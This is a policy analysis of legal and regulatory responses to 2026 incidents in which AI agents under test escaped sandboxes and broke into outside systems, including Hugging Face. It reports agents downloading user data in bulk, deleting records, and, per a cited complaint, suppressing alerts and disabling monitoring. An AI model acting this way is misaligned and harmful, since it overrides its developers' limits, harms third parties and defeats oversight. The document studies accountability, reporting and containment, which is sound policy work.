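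Data-breach laws put the duty to report a breach on the organisation that held the data. That makes sense when the intruder is an anonymous criminal who will never report anything, but it works badly when the intruder is a well-known company with complete records of what its agent did. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a company that noticed nothing, so that company could not begin to warn its users until Anthropic contacted it, and Anthropic had no legal deadline for doing so.

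The simplest fix would be to require whoever runs an agent to notify the owner of any system it enters without permission, within a few days of finding out. This rule would not have to define a catastrophe, and it would put little burden on developers, since Anthropic has already given such notice within three days. OpenAI also said in July that it was notifying the owners of other services where its agents had used exposed accounts.

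### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have reported near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

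Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters and usually have the same causes. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Claude's January break-in used a route that another Claude model later found. If Anthropic had noticed the break-in at the time and told Irregular's other customers, those customers could have closed the connection before Google's and Meta's models used it.

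Proposals for AI differ mainly in who would see the reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested that developers share safety-critical information with government and with each other, and that independent experts receive the most important parts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel reads the report as allowing for a public registry like those for aviation and medicines. A Bloomberg editorial, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, calls on Congress to consider mandatory but confidential reports of serious agent incidents.

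One objection is that nobody can define a near miss precisely enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure. A loose definition would also give the regulator more reports than it could handle. Ten analysts who each read one report a day would need about eight years to read 20,000.

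OpenAI is writing internal rules for when staff must escalate concerns about a model's behaviour, such as attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing a third party's security controls. A reporting law could use the same list, requiring full reports only on the most severe cases and simple counts of the rest. Such a law would have covered the warnings of May and June.

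Confidentiality can protect a company's reputation at the expense of the people it harmed, so a confidential report should never replace a warning to the victim. As in aviation, legal protection for those who report should not cover incidents in which somebody was harmed. Otherwise, a developer whose agent broke into a company could gain immunity from that company's legal claims by reporting the break-in.

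The comparison with aviation is also limited because an AI developer may be able to hide a near miss more easily than an airline can. Several people usually witness a near collision between aircraft, and any of them can report it. A near miss in a sandbox may leave no trace outside the developer's logs. A confidential reporting system for AI would have to accept reports from individual employees and protect them from retaliation, and it would still miss any near misses that nobody at the company noticed.

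In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They think decisions about how officials sort incoming reports will help shape the law for years.

### Independent investigations

Finding out why a model did something takes longer than reporting what happened. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged developers to keep records of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in a May report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

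METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to its source in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

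METR and Redwood Research's six-day inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind and left out the role of training. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

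Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also kept the final say over publication, though the investigators describe only a power to remove non-public information. Even so, the restrictions all concerned OpenAI's own conduct, the subject that most needed an outside inquiry. In OpenAI's defence, it had no legal duty to allow an outside investigation, and within six weeks of the attack the public had a detailed outside account of how the agents behaved.

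Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

### Embedded assessors

Both companies have since given outside evaluators longer-term internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

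The longest delays in the table came before anyone noticed an incident or before a company that knew about it told anyone. An embedded assessor could shorten these delays. An assessor reading OpenAI's internal reports in late May could have given a second opinion on the message board about six weeks before the attack. How much an assessor helps depends on the scope of their work. One whom OpenAI has asked to study a model's reasoning may never see a network alert.

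Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records. METR's access depends on a contract with the company it is assessing. A developer that dislikes the findings can decline to renew the contract, and developers that never sign one face no outside scrutiny of this kind.

Aviation again offers a stronger model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes whether or not the airline agrees, and American law bars using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A similar rule for AI would make it easier for developers to cooperate with investigators. LASST built much of its lawsuit on the investigation that OpenAI had invited. Under such a rule, victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case with the underlying logs and messages.

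## What can regulators and legislators do?

Regulators can demand a developer's records and take the developer to court over unsafe or misleading practices. In the European Union, they can also fine developers or restrict their models. But regulators mostly act after an intrusion, and no American or British regulator has clear power to set rules for a hacking test before it starts. Legislators could create that power, though their proposals differ over whether to regulate the tests, regulate the models or set liability rules for accidents.

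### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant harm, which avoids the main obstacle to prosecuting a developer for hacking.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company during an Anthropic test, it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which could well be a substantial injury. The users couldn't have avoided it because they didn't know about the test. Anthropic could argue that hacking tests make its products safer, but that benefit didn't depend on an accidental internet connection.

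Those users weren't Anthropic's customers, but that may not matter. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling for the FTC against Neovi, whose website let people create cheques without proving they owned the account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and the court held the company responsible even though it had not intended the fraud.

The attack on Hugging Face is a weaker unfairness case. The agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, so the FTC would have to rely mostly on harm that might have happened.

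The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A developer could be engaging in such a practice if it promises sealed, closely monitored tests and then runs them with nobody watching. The FTC would still have to show that people choosing a chatbot care how its maker tests other models.

Johnson reports that some experts think the FTC could investigate and fine developers on these grounds. The fine is doubtful, because the FTC generally can't impose a penalty for a first violation of this law. It can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of it. The order also has to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have reasonable data security without explaining what that involved. An order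 against an AI developer would need to name specific measures, such as testing every network path before a run.

The FTC is still collecting evidence. It began investigating in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks about security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency is considering a deception case. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

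On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It has sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, which it did not name, and plans to approach more organisations. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thinks the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that the government would scrutinise it disproportionately. This focus is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and the other recipients are unknown.

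The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. In early October, the group announced that all AI companies must give notice of incidents immediately and fix them, in response to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. An announcement can't create legal penalties by itself, so the mandate's strength depends on what else the government can threaten to do.

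### State attorneys general

State officials have gone further than the FTC. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, asking it to stop all tests of the kind that had led to the hacking until it could show they were under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also asked it not to punish whistleblowers. The letter had no legal force, but the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed it with a subpoena on 24 August.

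At least eight states sued OpenAI in mid-October under their consumer protection laws. The suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, but the states also cite the hacking incidents as further evidence that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

Combining harm to children with hacking gives the states more serious injuries to show a court, but a settlement could address the harm to children and leave out the hacking. A settlement that covered both might set a standard without a new law. After Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' safety on its platforms, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

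California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, shows how hard it can be to get information by subpoena. OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company has engaged constructively with the state. The lawsuit should at least settle the dispute over documents, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over.

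Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies on 18 November. It concerns what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" (Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*, 2026). Mayes named neither the banks nor the other companies, so it is impossible to tell whether any agent broke in. Some of the activity could be much less serious, such as agents operating inside accounts with the customers' permission. Major banks have begun blocking such agents.

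### Bills in Congress

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm compared OpenAI's agents to employees. The hearing drew attention to the gap in hacking law but didn't produce agreement on how to fill it. Johnson found broad agreement that somebody should hold the companies accountable, but no agreement on whether to do it through existing statutes, regulators, lawsuits or new laws.

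The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, deals directly with agent intrusions and would penalise developers for lacking reasonable safeguards. An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to submit their most advanced models for government evaluation before release. That bill would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because the prototype that carried out most of it was never meant for release.

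### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

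The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Formal requests carry more weight than voluntary exchanges because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

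Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

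### The exemption for research and testing

The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Legal experts who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies were testing, and that the act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

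People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The act gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Including development would have little purpose if nothing a developer did before release counted. But a developer can argue that the duty starts only when the model goes on sale, and that it then also covers how the developer built the model.

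The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act uses to mean testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face may not count as such testing, even though it happened in the real world, because OpenAI had intended to keep its agents inside a laboratory.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on sale. It could say that once a model is on sale, its developer has to manage the model's risks for as long as the model exists, even when testing a version with reduced safeguards. If the Commission won on that argument alone, developers could stay outside the act by running their most dangerous tests before release, when they know least about what a model will do. Legislators could prevent this by removing the exemption for any test in which a model might reach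 other people's systems.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's national AI plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails. The following June, an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare statistics portal. After the breach became public, the government began planning a crackdown, as Information Age reported in November. Australia can penalise a company that does business there, but it can't easily inspect a test environment in another country, so it would depend on the developer's cooperation or on a foreign regulator.

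On 30 November, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December, reports that Burnham wants this agreement before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

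Seeking a G20 agreement before passing a British law has some merit, since most of the companies involved are American and a British law would reach only part of what they do. But the G20 includes rivals such as the United States and China, and an agreement among them is likely to be slow and vague. Britain also has its own problem to deal with, because AISI, a government body, ran one of the tests that went wrong. AISI has already tightened its rules, but a later government could relax them more easily than it could change a statute.

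### Five proposed remedies

The main proposals would have helped in different incidents.

| Remedy | Incident it would have changed most | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory containment standards for tests | The break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Ajeya Cotra of METR; Bloomberg's editorial writers, who want outside audits |
| Licences for the most capable hacking models | Hugging Face, but only if the licence covered internal tests | OpenAI's Sam Altman, in 2023 |
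| Statutory duty of care | Anthropic's malicious package, by letting the security vendor recover its costs | Senators Hawley and Murphy, in a similar form |
| Safe harbour for firms that meet a standard | Irregular's tests, by rewarding a check of the network | Bloomberg's editorial writers, for responsible researchers |
| Accountability framework proposed by developers | AISI's tests, by settling in advance who answered for the agents | Ciaran Martin |

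**Containment standards.** A law could require anyone who tests a capable model with reduced safeguards to block outside connections, check the block before each run, watch the agents live, and give somebody the authority to stop them. The Bloomberg editorial republished by Advisor Perspectives also calls for Congress to require outside audits of test environments for models with advanced attack skills.

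Detailed rules may go out of date quickly. Before the summer, an inspector might well have approved OpenAI's sandbox, which had no direct internet access and used a commercial package server, and missed the flaws that mattered. A better rule would set the required outcome, that no test machine can reach an outside address without approval, and require independent specialists to try to get around the restriction. Standards for tests would also not cover agents that developers use in their daily work. Boone notes that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own discovery that such agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

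**Licensing.** Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission to build, test or sell a model above some level of hacking ability. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

The White House has already tried something similar without a new statute. Advisor Perspectives reports that in June it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and pressured OpenAI to withhold one of its own, without publicly explaining why. The companies have since released the models with tight limits on security work.

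A licence that applied only at release would have missed most of the test incidents. It wouldn't stop many criminals either, because the attackers in Anthropic's September threat report used the company's less capable models, and other criminals can download open-weight models. It would probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's investigators had to use a Chinese model after American models refused their requests. The Bloomberg editorial therefore recommends giving defenders broad access to the best models while restricting features such as unsupervised internet connections and access to credentials.

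A statute could require developers to take reasonable care to keep their agents out of other people's systems. To help most victims, it would also have to cover purely financial losses, which ordinary negligence law often excludes.

A duty like this can cover new methods because judges ask what was reasonable at the time. But developers would have little guidance in advance, since courts might take years to decide what counts as adequate containment, and by then the models and sandboxes will have changed. The duty is also enforced only if somebody sues. Hugging Face has chosen not to, and some victims never noticed an intrusion. Letting a regulator enforce the duty would solve part of that problem.

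A **safe harbour** is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it has met a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if they follow an established security framework, such as NIST's. A similar rule for hacking tests would have given Anthropic and Irregular a strong reason to check the network, because they would have lost their protection if they missed the check.

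Shielding developers from liability if they meet a security standard would encourage them to meet it, but would leave victims to cover their own losses. If OpenAI's sandbox had met the standard in force in July, Hugging Face would have borne the cost of an attack it did nothing to provoke. A narrower protection would be fairer. Connecticut's data breach law, for example, spares businesses that meet a standard from punitive damages but still requires them to compensate the people they harmed.

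In September, Martin responded to an open letter in which about 100 companies had called for much stronger cyber defences. He accepts that many leaders of AI companies are acting in good faith, but criticises them for creating problems and then writing letters that ask governments and the security industry to solve them. He wants their next letter to describe an "operationally and technically realistic" system of legal accountability for what AI agents do in cyberspace.

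Martin distinguishes the danger of criminals using AI from that of agents their owners fail to control. He thinks defenders have coped well with the criminals so far, and finds it absurd that people might have more to fear from their own models than from hostile states. His optimism about criminals looks less justified after Anthropic's September report, which described the theft of data from about 200 organisations through one software provider. The report doesn't weaken his argument about accountability, because a developer can control its own agents far more easily than it can control criminals.

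A useful proposal would have to cover the cases that existing contracts handle badly. It would specify who pays when a contractor leaves a network open, and who is responsible when a government tester runs a company's model. It could also give victims a way to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it, but needed OpenAI's help to learn whose it was.

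If developers help write the rules, they could favor themselves, for instance by shifting responsibility to their customers, as their contracts already do. They could also spend years discussing a framework while continuing to run tests. Legislators can reduce both risks by setting a deadline and treating the developers' proposals as evidence to compare with proposals from victims, insurers and security specialists. The developers' input is still useful because they know best which controls their agents have already got past.
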